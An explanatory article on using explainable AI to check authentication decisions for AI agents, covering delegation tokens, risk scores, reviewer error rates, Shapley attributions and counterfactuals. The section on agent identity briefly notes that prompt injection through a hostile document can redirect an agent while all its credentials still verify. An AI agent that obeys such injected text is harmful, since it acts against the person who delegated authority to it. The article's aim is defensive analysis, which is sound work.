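# Explainable AI as an aid to checking authentication decisions in agent systems

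## Authentication in agent systems: what is checked and what can be explained

Authentication checks that a person or a piece of software is who or what it claims to be. Authorization is the separate step of deciding what an authenticated party may do. For decades the party asking for access was usually a person with a password. Now it is often an agent, an AI system that acts through tools such as email, databases or payment services, for itself or on someone's behalf. Trained models also do part of the checking. They compare faces, rate logins for risk and detect unusual behaviour in a session, usually producing a number without an explanation.

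Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to show, in a form people can read, why a model produced its output, for example by listing the inputs that mattered most. In authentication, the hope is that people who can see why a check passed or failed will more often notice when it was wrong.

"Authentication in agent systems" can mean establishing which agent is calling a service and for whom, or using AI to carry out authentication checks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists biometric matching, validation of identity evidence and fraud detection among the uses of AI in identity systems. Explanation methods apply mainly to the second meaning, because they explain trained models, and most mechanisms for authenticating agents don't contain one.

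### One request to a payroll service

Suppose Dana, who runs a warehouse team, tells her agent to fetch the team's November overtime hours from the company's payroll service. Her request must pass several checks before the agent gets the data. Some are rule-based, which means they follow a fixed procedure that ends in yes or no. Others are learned. In these, a trained model outputs a score, and the system accepts or refuses based on that score.

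| Check | Party checked | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face match that unlocks a key on Dana's phone | Dana | Learned | Similarity score |
| Signature made with that key | Dana | Rule-based | Valid or invalid |
| Risk of the login | Dana | Learned | Risk score |
| Agent's certificate | The agent | Rule-based | Valid or invalid |
| Delegation token | The agent, acting for Dana | Rule-based | Valid or invalid |
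| Behaviour during the session | The agent | Learned | Risk level |

Dana's login already combines the two kinds. Her phone compares the camera image with a stored template of her face, and a good enough match unlocks a cryptographic key. The phone signs a random challenge with the key, and the company's login server verifies the signature. The July 2025 volume of NIST's digital identity guidelines permits biometrics only in combination with a physical authenticator, which here is the phone. One reason is that a face is not secret, since anyone can photograph it.

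The login server can also take into account the network address, the location, the timing of requests and the browser. Microsoft's *What are risk detections?*, which documents a login service for companies, describes the resulting sign-in risk as a probability attached to a given authentication.

Next, the agent has to prove its identity with a short-lived certificate that the company's infrastructure issued to that particular running process. The payroll service checks the issuer's signature and the expiry date. In *AI Identity*, a review of about 80 sources on identity for agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe SPIFFE as the most mature standard for such certificates. They also note that the certificate proves that the service is communicating with a trusted process, but doesn't guarantee what that process will do next.

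The agent also needs a delegation, which grants it some of Dana's authority. This is usually carried in a token under OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens on which a user allows an app to read a calendar. The token can name Dana as the source of the authority and the agent as the party using it, and it lists what the agent may do. Verifying the token is part of authentication. Comparing its list with the request is authorization, which in this case allows a request for overtime hours but not one for bank details. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards of this kind to agents and defines no new protocol. By September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, had adopted the draft.

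If Dana's agent passes part of the job to a subagent, the permissions should narrow at each step. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles a single step well, but that no deployed standard verifies a chain of several steps. An access token may also stay valid long after Dana has left, so NIST forbids services from treating the token alone as evidence that she is present.

The last check is on the agent's behaviour. Microsoft sells risk detection that records a baseline of each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it, such as a spike in sign-ins or access to resources the agent does not usually use. If Dana's agent normally reads a dozen records on a Friday and requests nine hundred on a Tuesday night, such a system should flag this. Microsoft classes all these detections as offline, meaning they run after the activity, so the payroll data might be gone before the flag appears.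 Microsoft combines the detections into a risk level, which companies can use to block agents. One of the signals is a sign-in by a risky user during delegation, so a doubtful score for Dana can count against her agent.

In this behavioural check, a learned model judges an agent, so both senses of the subject apply. This is also the only step in the payroll request where explaining a model's score could help someone decide whether to trust the agent.

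### How an agent's identity differs from a person's

Identity systems for people rely heavily on bodily features such as fingerprints and facial geometry, which stay roughly stable between enrolment and the check. Otsuka and colleagues compare people and agents in four respects (substrate, persistence, verifiability and legal standing) and find that agents have no equivalent of the body in any of them. An agent consists of model weights, instructions, credentials and access to tools, all of which its operator can change. Its working context resets often. It has no legal personality, so any authority it has comes from a person or an organisation.

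The same model weights can also run in thousands of places at once, and each copy has the same claim to the model's name. A credential may identify different layers of an agent: the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the single running process, or the delegated authority. Dana's payroll service checked the running process and the delegation. Those checks did not cover the agent's instructions, the level at which Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses. Hostile text in a document can redirect an agent (prompt injection) without changing the model or any credential, so all the signatures in the payroll request would still verify.

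Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, similarly distinguishes the identity of a piece of software from the identity of one running instance of it. She adds that knowing which software is making a request is very little help in deciding whether to allow it.

One response is to check more often and tie the identity to more facts. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity bound to verifiable claims, such as a signature over its current code and model, and validating that identity again at every critical operation. These checks would detect swapped code but would probably miss an agent misled by a malicious document, because its code and model would be unchanged.

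Practice lags well behind such proposals. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST post from August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo report that people commonly give agents their own passwords. If Dana had done this, the payroll service would have recorded the visit as Dana's, and no explanation method could identify the agent from that record.

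### Thresholds and wrong decisions

A learned check needs a threshold, the score at which it changes from accept to reject. Say that Dana's phone accepts a face match at 0.60 or above. If her sister picks up the phone, scores 0.63 and unlocks the key, that is a false acceptance: an impostor gets through. If Dana herself, in a dim stairwell and new glasses, scores 0.58, the phone refuses her, and that is a false rejection. Moving the threshold to 0.65 would stop the sister and refuse Dana more often. (Risk scores usually run the other way, with refusal above the threshold.)

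NIST requires a biometric system to falsely match no more than one impostor comparison in 10,000 for every demographic group, and recommends that it fail to match a genuine user less than 5% of the time. Over 10,000 attempts of each kind, that allows one false match and almost 500 failures to recognise the right person. The limit on false matches is stricter because a genuine user can try again or use another method. That limit covers only impostors who present their own face. Separate requirements cover masks and doctored video feeds.

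Rule-based checks also let impostors through, because many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A thief who copies the agent's token from a log file will pass the signature check. The check works as designed in this case, so nothing in it needs explaining. As a remedy, Fisher and Galluzzo describe tying the token to a key that its rightful holder must prove it has.

When a signature check fails, a log entry can record which condition was not met, such as having the right key, an unaltered message or an unexpired certificate. Anyone with the same inputs can repeat the check and get the same result. It may still be unclear how a wrong key came to be there, but that is a question about the company's systems.

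Dana's score of 0.58 fell below the threshold of 0.60. Bad light, new glasses, an old reference photo or a stranger who looks rather like her could each have produced that score. Running the model again on the same image would only give 0.58 again, which wouldn't help the reviewer, the person who examines the decision. The reviewer wants to know what lowered the score, because the answer might show whether the cause was bad light in the stairwell or a different person. Explanation methods are meant to provide that answer.

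### Five kinds of explanation and three kinds of user

The most basic explanation is the score itself, shown to the reviewer alongside the threshold. An attribution gives each input feature a share of the score. In a risky login, for example, an unfamiliar device might contribute 0.30 and the hour 0.12. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the decision, for example that the same login would have passed from Dana's usual laptop. A saliency map is a heatmap marking the regions of an image that affected the score, perhaps the area around the glasses. A written reason is an explanation that a language model produces in ordinary language, for instance that the jaw looks narrower in the new photo than in the old one.

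Any of these can mislead. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the decision. If the written reason is Dana's jaw but the score fell because of glare on her lenses, the reason is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. Overreliance, also called automation bias, occurs when a person accepts a system's decision that is wrong. A reviewer who sees the sister's 0.63, reads "match" and lets her through has over-relied on the score. A fluent explanation might make overreliance worse. Fisher and Galluzzo describe a related habit among people who supervise agents, who get so many approval requests that they click "allow" by reflex.

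Different readers need different explanations. A reviewer making an immediate decision has perhaps a minute and needs the information that best helps tell a wrong score from a right one. An auditor looks back over weeks or months, often across many cases, and cares more about faithfulness, because a plausible but false explanation would lead the inquiry to the wrong cause. The auditor also depends on an audit record, a tamper-evident account of each check, because the details needed to explain a decision may otherwise be lost.

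A person who is refused access wants to get in, or at least to learn what went wrong. NIST requires organisations to plan for redress, and says the process should be transparent and easy for legitimate claimants yet resistant to exploitation. These aims conflict when a refusal is explained, because an explanation that is safe to show a reviewer may be unsafe to show the person refused. For example, "You would have passed from your usual laptop" is useful to Dana, but at least as useful to someone who has stolen her password.

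### The promise made for authentication

Rjoub, Bentahar and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* that explanations help in authentication when a decision rests on patterns too complex for people to interpret, such as a user's typing rhythm or mouse movements. They write that explainable AI "has the potential to improve the accuracy and reliability of authentication processes" and can also increase users' trust and understanding.

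The survey cites two supporting studies on authentication. One describes a system that continuously monitors a user's behaviour and lets the user interpret its decisions. The other used explanation techniques to build an attack that imitates the signatures on which fingerprinting and biometric systems rely. As the survey describes them, neither study compared how many wrong decisions were found by people who had explanations and people who did not. The attack suggests instead that explanations can help an impostor.

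The survey's discussion of access control comes closer to a test. It covers a method that produces a heatmap of the pixels that led a network to judge a face image genuine or morphed (blended from two people's photos). The developers removed the artefacts the method had marked and observed how the network's decision changed. This gives evidence about whether the heatmap is faithful, meaning that it marks what the network relied on, but doesn't show whether a border guard or fraud analyst would catch more morphed photos by using it.

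Accuracy, trust and understanding also don't always improve together. If explanations make a reviewer trust every decision more, correct or not, the reviewer will overturn fewer errors, yet a survey of user satisfaction would still show a success. Rjoub and colleagues also hope that models which explain themselves will save money by reducing the need for human oversight, which is in tension with using explanations to help the human overseer. They acknowledged that widespread use was a long way off. Researchers could test whether explanations help reviewers by giving some the score alone and others the score with an explanation, including decisions known to be wrong, and counting how many of those each group catches.

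## When an explanation can help a reviewer catch an error: the theory

Most explanation methods describe how a model reached its output, but a reviewer has to decide whether that output is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, blame this mismatch for the mixed results of experiments in which a person makes the final decision with advice from an AI system. They argue that an explanation improves such decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice with less effort than working out the answer from scratch.

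### Checking an answer without redoing the task

In Fok and Weld's main example, a person must decide whether any path leads from a maze's entrance to its exit, and an AI system answers yes or no. Given only the answer, the person can trust it blindly or solve the maze. If the system also draws its path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, and then has to solve only the mazes where the drawn path fails. Together, the person and the system can outperform either one alone, even if the system is less accurate than the person. Fok and Weld compare the drawn path to a certificate in computer science. For some problems, a proposed solution can be checked quickly even though finding one may take exponential time.

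Attributions rarely work like this. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that opens with praise and ends by calling the film terrible. A model labels it positive, and the explanation highlights the praise. Those words may well have driven the prediction, but a reviewer could not tell from the highlights alone that it is wrong.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental tasks from published studies by whether the explanation allowed verification. It did in five, four on question answering and one on mazes, and in all five the person and the system together outperformed either alone. There was no such gain in 21 of the others. In the remaining three, people did as well with just the recommendation and a confidence score. This pattern supports their theory, but less strongly than a successful prediction would, because Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were out.

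Verification can be partial, and a drawing of 90% of the path through a maze might still save enough work to be useful. Verification can also be one-sided, since a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no other way through.

Suppose a reviewer is checking a risky login by Dana, and the attribution assigns 0.30 of the score to an unfamiliar device. That may describe the model faithfully, but the device could be Dana's new laptop or a thief's. A note that the device matches a laptop issued to Dana on Monday is closer to the drawn path, because the reviewer can check it against the company's inventory. Even this note is one-sided, because someone might have stolen the laptop.

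Fok and Weld conclude that an explanation's verifiability matters more than its faithfulness. A reason the reviewer can check can help even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision. A complete list of the model's weights is faithful but practically useless. They limit this claim to decisions on individual cases and think explanations may be better suited to an auditor's work.

### Objections and later replies

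Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a compatible account based on effort. They argue that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because, in the tasks used, the explanations barely reduced the effort of checking. On this view, the null results are weak evidence about explanations that are easier to check.

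Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject verifiability as the test of whether an explanation helps. They note that a program computes an explanation from the model's inputs and output, so the explanation can't add any information about the truth to what those already contain. They prove that a perfectly rational reviewer who already had the inputs and output would gain nothing from it. But real reviewers miss things, and an explanation can help them use information they already have, even if it doesn't reveal the answer. For example, a warning that the model is generally unreliable doesn't help reviewers verify a particular output, but it might lead them to rely more on their own knowledge.

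This objection is strong in authentication because a reviewer may have information the model lacks. If an attribution shows that a foreign network address produced most of Dana's risk score, the reviewer might remember that she is at a trade fair in Lyon and confirm it in the travel calendar. The attribution would have directed the reviewer to a fact that could verify the login, even though it couldn't verify the login itself. Fok and Weld's condition still holds if we apply it to the explanation together with the reviewer's own knowledge, but their pessimism about attributions then looks too general.

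Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on detecting deceptive hotel reviews, which Fok and Weld had listed as a failure. Heatmaps over the text raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. This can still count as a failure for Fok and Weld because they require the person and the AI system together to outperform each of them alone. That is also the relevant standard for a company deciding whether to add human review to an automatic check. However, heatmaps highlighting random words raised accuracy by about 7 points, so much of the gain may have had nothing to do with the content of the explanation.

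Whether an explanation helps expose an error also depends on what the reviewer has to judge. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. When people had to judge the AI system, for instance by predicting whether it was right, any benefit usually appeared only where the system was wrong. When they had to judge the image, any benefit usually appeared only where the system was right. A reviewer comparing two photographs of a face is judging images, which is the less promising case for catching errors.

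Fok and Weld's idea has nevertheless entered design practice. In *Verification-focused explanations*, a guidance page for designers, Microsoft recommends such explanations for complex visual reasoning and question answering. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire.

### When review lowers the number of errors

Even a reviewer who catches errors will also introduce some, by overturning decisions that were right. Suppose a learned check gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. Reviewers overturn a share *h* of the wrong decisions and a share *f* of the right ones. Out of *N* decisions, review removes *N* × *e* × *h* errors and adds *N* × (1 − *e*) × *f*. It lowers the total only if *e* × *h* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, which is the same as:

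*h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

If 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, *e* is 0.05 and the ratio must exceed 0.95/0.05, or 19. Reviewers must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The rates *h* and *f* in this table are illustrative.

| Review | *h* | *f* | Wrong decisions caught | Right decisions overturned | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 0 | 50 |
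| Score only | 0.40 | 0.04 | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| With a persuasive explanation | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 19 | 59 |
| With a discriminating explanation | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 | 19 | 39 |

Reviewers who see only the score are ten times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. But right decisions are so much more common that reviewing them all still increases the number of errors from 50 to 68.

The required ratio depends heavily on which cases reach the reviewer. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the ratio is 999. If a company sends reviewers only cases near the threshold, and a quarter of those are wrong, the ratio falls to 3. Selecting cases well may therefore help a review team as much as a better explanation would.

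So far every error has counted the same. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a problem in signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise. This theory also gives a rule for unequal costs, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to people checking AI-assisted work. If a needless correction and a missed error have the same cost, a reviewer should overturn a decision when the evidence is at least (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to arise from a wrong decision as from a right one. If the costs differ, the reviewer multiplies that threshold by the cost of a needless correction divided by the cost of a missed error.

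If all 1,000 decisions are acceptances, and letting in an impostor does ten times as much harm as refusing a legitimate person, the required ratio drops from 19 to 1.9. Even the reviewers who see only the score are then worth having. If a wrongful refusal counts as one unit of harm, they reduce the total harm from errors from 500 units to 338.

### Persuading and discriminating

In the table, the persuasive explanation makes reviewers accept more decisions, both right and wrong. Errors fall from 68 to 59, so a study that reported only accuracy would show an improvement, even though reviewers catch 10 wrong decisions instead of 20. Total errors fall because reviewers overrule fewer decisions, and accepting every decision would have left even fewer errors. The discriminating explanation helps reviewers tell wrong decisions from right ones, and its row is the only one in which review leaves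 fewer errors than the check alone.

When impostors are weighted ten times as heavily, the persuasive explanation raises the loss due to errors from 338 units to 419, while the discriminating one lowers it to 219.

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) argue that, in AI-assisted decisions generally, an explanation can raise final accuracy merely by making people agree with recommendations more often. Final accuracy is the share of all decisions in which people keep a right recommendation or overturn a wrong one. They therefore recommend reporting reliance and decision quality separately.

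Persuasion can sometimes improve decisions. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a stronger general tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI system is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when it is less accurate. Fok and Weld similarly think it sensible for someone who is right 60% of the time to defer to a system that is right 99.999% of the time. But a reviewer who defers on every case provides no safeguard against the system's errors, however accurate it is.

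Measured rates from an experiment on used-car prices show the pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the overall advice. Others also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, with written explanations. People who saw the fullest display were more accurate than those who saw only the overall advice (66.9% against 61.8%), but they overturned less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%).

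With a quarter of the advice wrong, *h*/*f* had to exceed 3. It was about 1.4 with the plain advice and about 1.6 with the fullest display, so the system alone would have done better in both cases. The drop in errors caught is less certain than the rise in agreement, because the differences on wrong advice across all four versions of the display were not statistically significant. However, when Mishra and colleagues pooled the versions with and without explanations, they found that showing the separate assessments reduced the share of wrong advice overturned. They suggest that the extra material described how the system reached its advice but added no evidence about the car, which fits Fok and Weld's argument.

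Accuracy can also stay level while the kind of error changes. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, the ability to tell two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between people who got AI recommendations and people who worked unaided. But those with recommendations required less evidence before saying yes, and the estimated shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. Greater knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not prevent the shift. If reviewers asking "is this the same person?" shifted in the same way, they would let in more impostors with no change in overall accuracy.

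### Why a good impostor leaves little to explain

An explanation can show a reviewer more after a false rejection than after a false acceptance. When Dana's phone rejects her with a score of 0.58, something has lowered her score, and a faithful explanation can highlight the cause, perhaps glare on her new glasses. The reviewer can see the glare and ask for another picture.

When her sister passes with a score of 0.63, it is because the two faces are alike. A faithful explanation correctly marks their eyes and jaws as similar, which gives the reviewer more reason to accept the sister. Fok and Weld use "plausible but wrong" for cases like this, in which the system makes a bad decision for a credible reason.

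The threshold makes matters worse because it has already excluded the impostors who scored as unusual, so those left among the accepted cases are the convincing ones. *You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020) makes the similar point that people who present someone else's identity card must resemble the photograph well enough to be believable. Its experiments therefore paired faces that other people had rated as similar.

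Logins have the same problem. If a thief controls Dana's laptop and works during her usual hours, the explanation will be full of reassuring entries, such as known device, usual city and normal time. The car-price experiment suggests that reviewers might catch fewer errors when the entries agree like this. Where the photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed, showing both cut the share of wrong advice that people overturned from 37.5% to 25.0%, although the system was no more accurate on those cars than on the others.

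The contrast has limits. An unfamiliar laptop in a foreign city could belong to Dana on holiday or to a thief, so an odd feature gives the reviewer something to investigate but does not establish who the user is. Some false acceptances also involve an odd feature, such as an unusual browser, to which the model gave too little weight. Even so, organisations are likely to hear more about false rejections, because Dana will complain if her phone refuses her, while her sister is unlikely to report that she got in.

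Impostors are also rare, which makes reviewers more likely to miss them. Weatherford and colleagues describe two possible reasons, drawn from research on visual searches such as baggage screening. Reviewers may stop looking once they have found a few resemblances. Or they may notice a discrepancy but require stronger evidence before rejecting the match, because photographs of one person can differ a lot. In one experiment in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people missed nearly half of the mismatches when these made up 10% of cases, but only a quarter when they made up 50%. However, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports mixed results across studies.

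Requiring more evidence when impostors are rare is partly rational. As *e* falls, (1 − *e*)/*e* rises, so a reviewer who wants to minimise total errors should overturn fewer decisions. An organisation that fears impostors more than complaints needs its reviewers to be more suspicious than minimising total errors would require.

### The rates theory cannot supply

The condition gives the ratio that *h* and *f* must exceed, but only experiments can determine their actual values. A heatmap might raise *h*, or it might lower both *h* and *f*, and its effect could differ between fraud analysts and border guards.

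Such experiments are hard to design. At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer who works through 100 cases sees about five wrong decisions, too few to estimate that person's *h* reliably. Making half of the cases wrong gives a more reliable estimate. But if reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, this estimate will overstate their *h* in ordinary work.

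## Explaining login and access risk scores: demonstrations and tests

Login and session risk scores suit explanation methods better than most learned checks, because their inputs usually have names a reviewer understands, such as the device, the hour and the network. In 2026 several research teams published systems that score sessions and attach an attribution to each score. Most of their results measure how well a model separates attackers from legitimate users. The results don't show how often a reviewer who sees the attribution would overturn a wrong decision, or a right one.

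### From session features to a decision

Most of these scores compare the current session with the same user's past sessions. *Pump Up Password Security!* (2022), a study of 31.3 million login attempts at a large online service, calls this risk-based authentication. The service monitors features of each login and requires more proof of identity when their values differ widely from those of earlier logins.

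Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, show how such a comparison becomes a number. They work at the security company CrowdStrike, on a live system that looks for intruders misusing customers' accounts. For each attribute *x* of a browser or device, the system estimates how typical it is of the user:

P(*x* | user) = (user's records with *x* + α) / (all the user's records + β)

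Here α is a small number that keeps a value new to the user from scoring exactly zero, and β is 1. If all 200 of Dana's records show Chrome, another Chrome session scores about 200/201, or 0.995, while her first Firefox session scores close to zero.

Rare values are often harmless. Drew and colleagues give the example of a company VPN that few people use, which would raise an anomaly score without being a bad sign. They therefore combine the anomaly score with a second score, based on investigators' rankings of risk factors from "somewhat good" to "extremely bad". The worst tier present dominates this second score, and each further factor in a tier adds less than the one before. They add the parts together so that investigators can still see what each one contributed, and cut the total off at 0 and 1.

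Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026), in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, use a weighted sum of eight features. "Zero trust" is the principle that a session earns no lasting trust by passing a login, so their system rescores each action in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. The formula is:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₈*f*₈ + λ*s*

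Each *f* is a feature scaled from 0 to 1, and each *w* is its weight. The last term is λ, which is 0.08, multiplied by *s*, an anomaly detector's measure of how abnormal the whole session is.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reputation of the network address | 0.22 |
| Login outside the user's normal hours | 0.18 |
| Rate of requests | 0.17 |
| Trust in the device | 0.14 |
| Recent failed logins | 0.12 |
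| Unusual session length | 0.08 |
| Sensitivity of the resource | 0.05 |
| New country | 0.04 |

The system lets a session continue if its risk score is below 50 out of 100. It asks for a second proof of identity if the score is at least 50 but below 80, and at 80 or above it restricts the session and raises an alert.

Suppose a session starts at night, sends requests at the maximum rate and comes from a completely untrusted device, while everything else is normal. These features add 18, 17 and 14 points, so the score without the anomaly term is 49 and the session continues. If the session also comes from a new country, the score rises to 53 and the system requires more proof. The country changes the outcome even though it has the smallest of the eight weights, and an explanation that listed only the three largest contributions would omit it.

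A system can also let a doubtful session continue with fewer permissions. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) connects such restrictions to the risk that remains after authentication, how critical the operation is and how much functionality the user would lose. Under such a rule, Dana's agent might still be able to read overtime hours after a doubtful login but not change anyone's bank details.

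### Dividing a score with Shapley values

In a weighted sum, a feature's contribution is its weight times its value. In most learned models, however, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so an attribution needs a rule for dividing their joint effect among them. The usual rule is the Shapley value, which is used in cooperative game theory to divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the most common tool in the systems described here, calculates or estimates these values.

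Ramalingam, Guest and colleagues, in *eXplainable AI(XAI) for Touch-Stroke Biometrics*, give the formula in this form:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ]

- φᵢ is the share of the score that goes to feature *i*.
- *F* is the full set of features, and |*F*| is the number of features in it.
- *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty group, and |*S*| is its size. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every such group.
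- *f*(*S*) is the model's score when only the features in *S* are present, and *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) is the score once *i* joins them.
- An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1, so 3! is 6. By convention 0! is 1.

The last bracket is the number of points that *i* adds to a group. The fraction before it is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. The result is the average number of points that *i* adds across every order in which the features can join one at a time.

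A simplified check on the behaviour of Dana's agent uses three yes-or-no features: a new network (N), an odd hour (H) and a tool the agent has not used before (T).

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| H | 15 |
| T | 20 |
| H and T | 25 |
| N | 30 |
| N and H | 35 |
| N and T | 70 |
| N, H and T | 75 |

Tonight all three are present. The score is 75, and the payroll service denies access at 60 or above. With three features there are six possible orders:

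| Order of joining | N adds | H adds | T adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, H, T | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| N, T, H | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| H, N, T | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| H, T, N | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| T, N, H | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| T, H, N | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| **Average** | **35** | **5** | **25** |

The formula gives the same result for N without listing the orders. N adds 20 to the empty group, 20 to H, 50 to T and 50 to H and T together. Multiplying these amounts by the groups' fractions, which are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and adding the results gives 35.

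The three values sum to 65, the difference between tonight's score of 75 and the starting score of 10. Shapley values always add up this way, so a reader can check whether a published example has left any out.

The Shapley values also don't show the reviewer that a new network and an unfamiliar tool raise the score more in combination than they do separately. A new network alone adds 20 points and an unfamiliar tool alone adds 10, but together they add 60, which is 30 more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley calculation splits the extra 30 evenly, so the reviewer sees only 35 for the network and 25 for the tool. A model in which a new network always added 35 points and an unfamiliar tool always added 25 would produce the same attribution, even though it would score a new network alone at 45 instead of 30.

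Most of the score comes from the two signals behind the 35 and 25 occurring together, which one might expect if somebody had stolen the agent's credentials. A reviewer who reads the numbers as separate concerns might dismiss each one, assuming that the agent has moved to another server and that Dana has given it a new task.

Exact calculation also requires much more computation as the number of features grows. Three features form eight combinations, eight form 256, and fifty form more than a million billion. Ramalingam and colleagues describe two faster methods. Kernel SHAP estimates the values by weighted regression and works with any model. Tree SHAP gives exact values, but only for models built from decision trees.

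### How the meaning of "absent" changes the result

A model usually can't run with an input missing, so the explanation program has to replace an absent feature with a substitute value. In the example, the substitutes were the agent's usual network, an ordinary hour and a familiar tool. Ramalingam and colleagues describe the typical starting point as the model's average prediction across a dataset.

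Suppose the program instead compares Dana's agent with agents belonging to travelling sales staff, which always connect from new networks. N is then present in every comparison, so it adds nothing. The starting score is 30, and T accounts for 40 of the remaining 45 points. The program could also ignore the orders and simply return one feature at a time to normal, leaving the others as they are. These choices give three attributions for one session and one model:

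| Method | N | H | T | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with the agent's usual sessions | 35 | 5 | 25 | 65 |
| Shapley values, compared with the sales agents | 0 | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Returning one feature at a time to normal | 50 | 5 | 40 | 95 |

All three are correct answers to different questions. A reviewer who doesn't know which question the program answered could conclude from the second row that the network did not contribute to the denial. The third row adds up to more than the whole score because it counts the joint effect of N and T twice.

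LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the main alternative to SHAP in these systems, can give different numbers from SHAP for the same session even if both work as intended. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. If nearly all the weight went to copies with a single change, LIME's result here would approach the values in the third row.

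### What would have changed the decision

At the threshold of 60, changing one feature at a time in the worked case gives these counterfactuals:

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | Deny |
| Usual network instead of a new one | 25 | Allow |
| Ordinary hour instead of an odd one | 70 | Deny |
| Familiar tool instead of an unfamiliar one | 35 | Allow |

Removing either N or T reverses the denial, but removing H does not. This shows that the denial depended on the network and the tool occurring together, which is part of what the Shapley values did not show. It also gives the reviewer something specific to investigate. If the company's infrastructure team confirms that it moved Dana's agent to a new server on Monday, N has an innocent explanation. Without N, the model would have given the session a score of only 25.

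The counterfactual still describes the model and cannot show who is using the session, because a thief who reached the company network would also have passed this check.

Unlike the Shapley values above, counterfactuals depend on the threshold. Suppose the service were stricter and denied access at a score of 20. The score would still be 75 and the attribution still 35, 5 and 25, but no single change would be enough to gain access. The agent would need both its usual network and a familiar tool, which would bring the score down to 15. A program that tested only single changes would find no counterfactual.

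Even at 60, a system has to choose which counterfactual to show. If it mentions only the network, the reviewer might never ask about the tool. Some changes are also more useful to one reader than to another. An applicant can try again from a different network but can't change the hour of a past login, whereas a reviewer can investigate either.

### Demonstrations on cloud sessions and logins

Pandey and colleagues tested their AWS system on 8,500 synthetic records, 1,275 of which represented attacks. The records imitate the activity of administrators, developers, ordinary employees and viewers. The main anomaly detector was an Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and flags records that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. When it flagged a session, it was right 94.4% of the time, and it caught 91.2% of the sessions it should have flagged. Pandey and colleagues assigned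 the risk labels from ranges of their own score, so these figures partly measure how well the detector reproduces that score. They call the results indicative and say the system still needs testing on real activity.

The explanations come from applying SHAP to XGBoost, a model made of many small decision trees and trained for comparison. However, a weighted sum sets the score that determines whether a session continues. The SHAP attributions therefore describe a different model from the formula behind the decision, which is a problem of faithfulness. SHAP is hardly needed to explain the formula, since its weights are visible.

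The paper's example is a session that scored 87.3 and led to a restriction. It came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, at 02:47, though the user normally worked between 08:30 and 18:00. It made 847 requests an hour, compared with the usual 201. SHAP assigned 0.31 to the network address, 0.27 to the hour and 0.22 to the request rate. These values exactly match the average sizes of the three features' contributions over all 8,500 records. That would be an odd coincidence for such an extreme session, so the example is weak evidence of what SHAP shows in an individual case.

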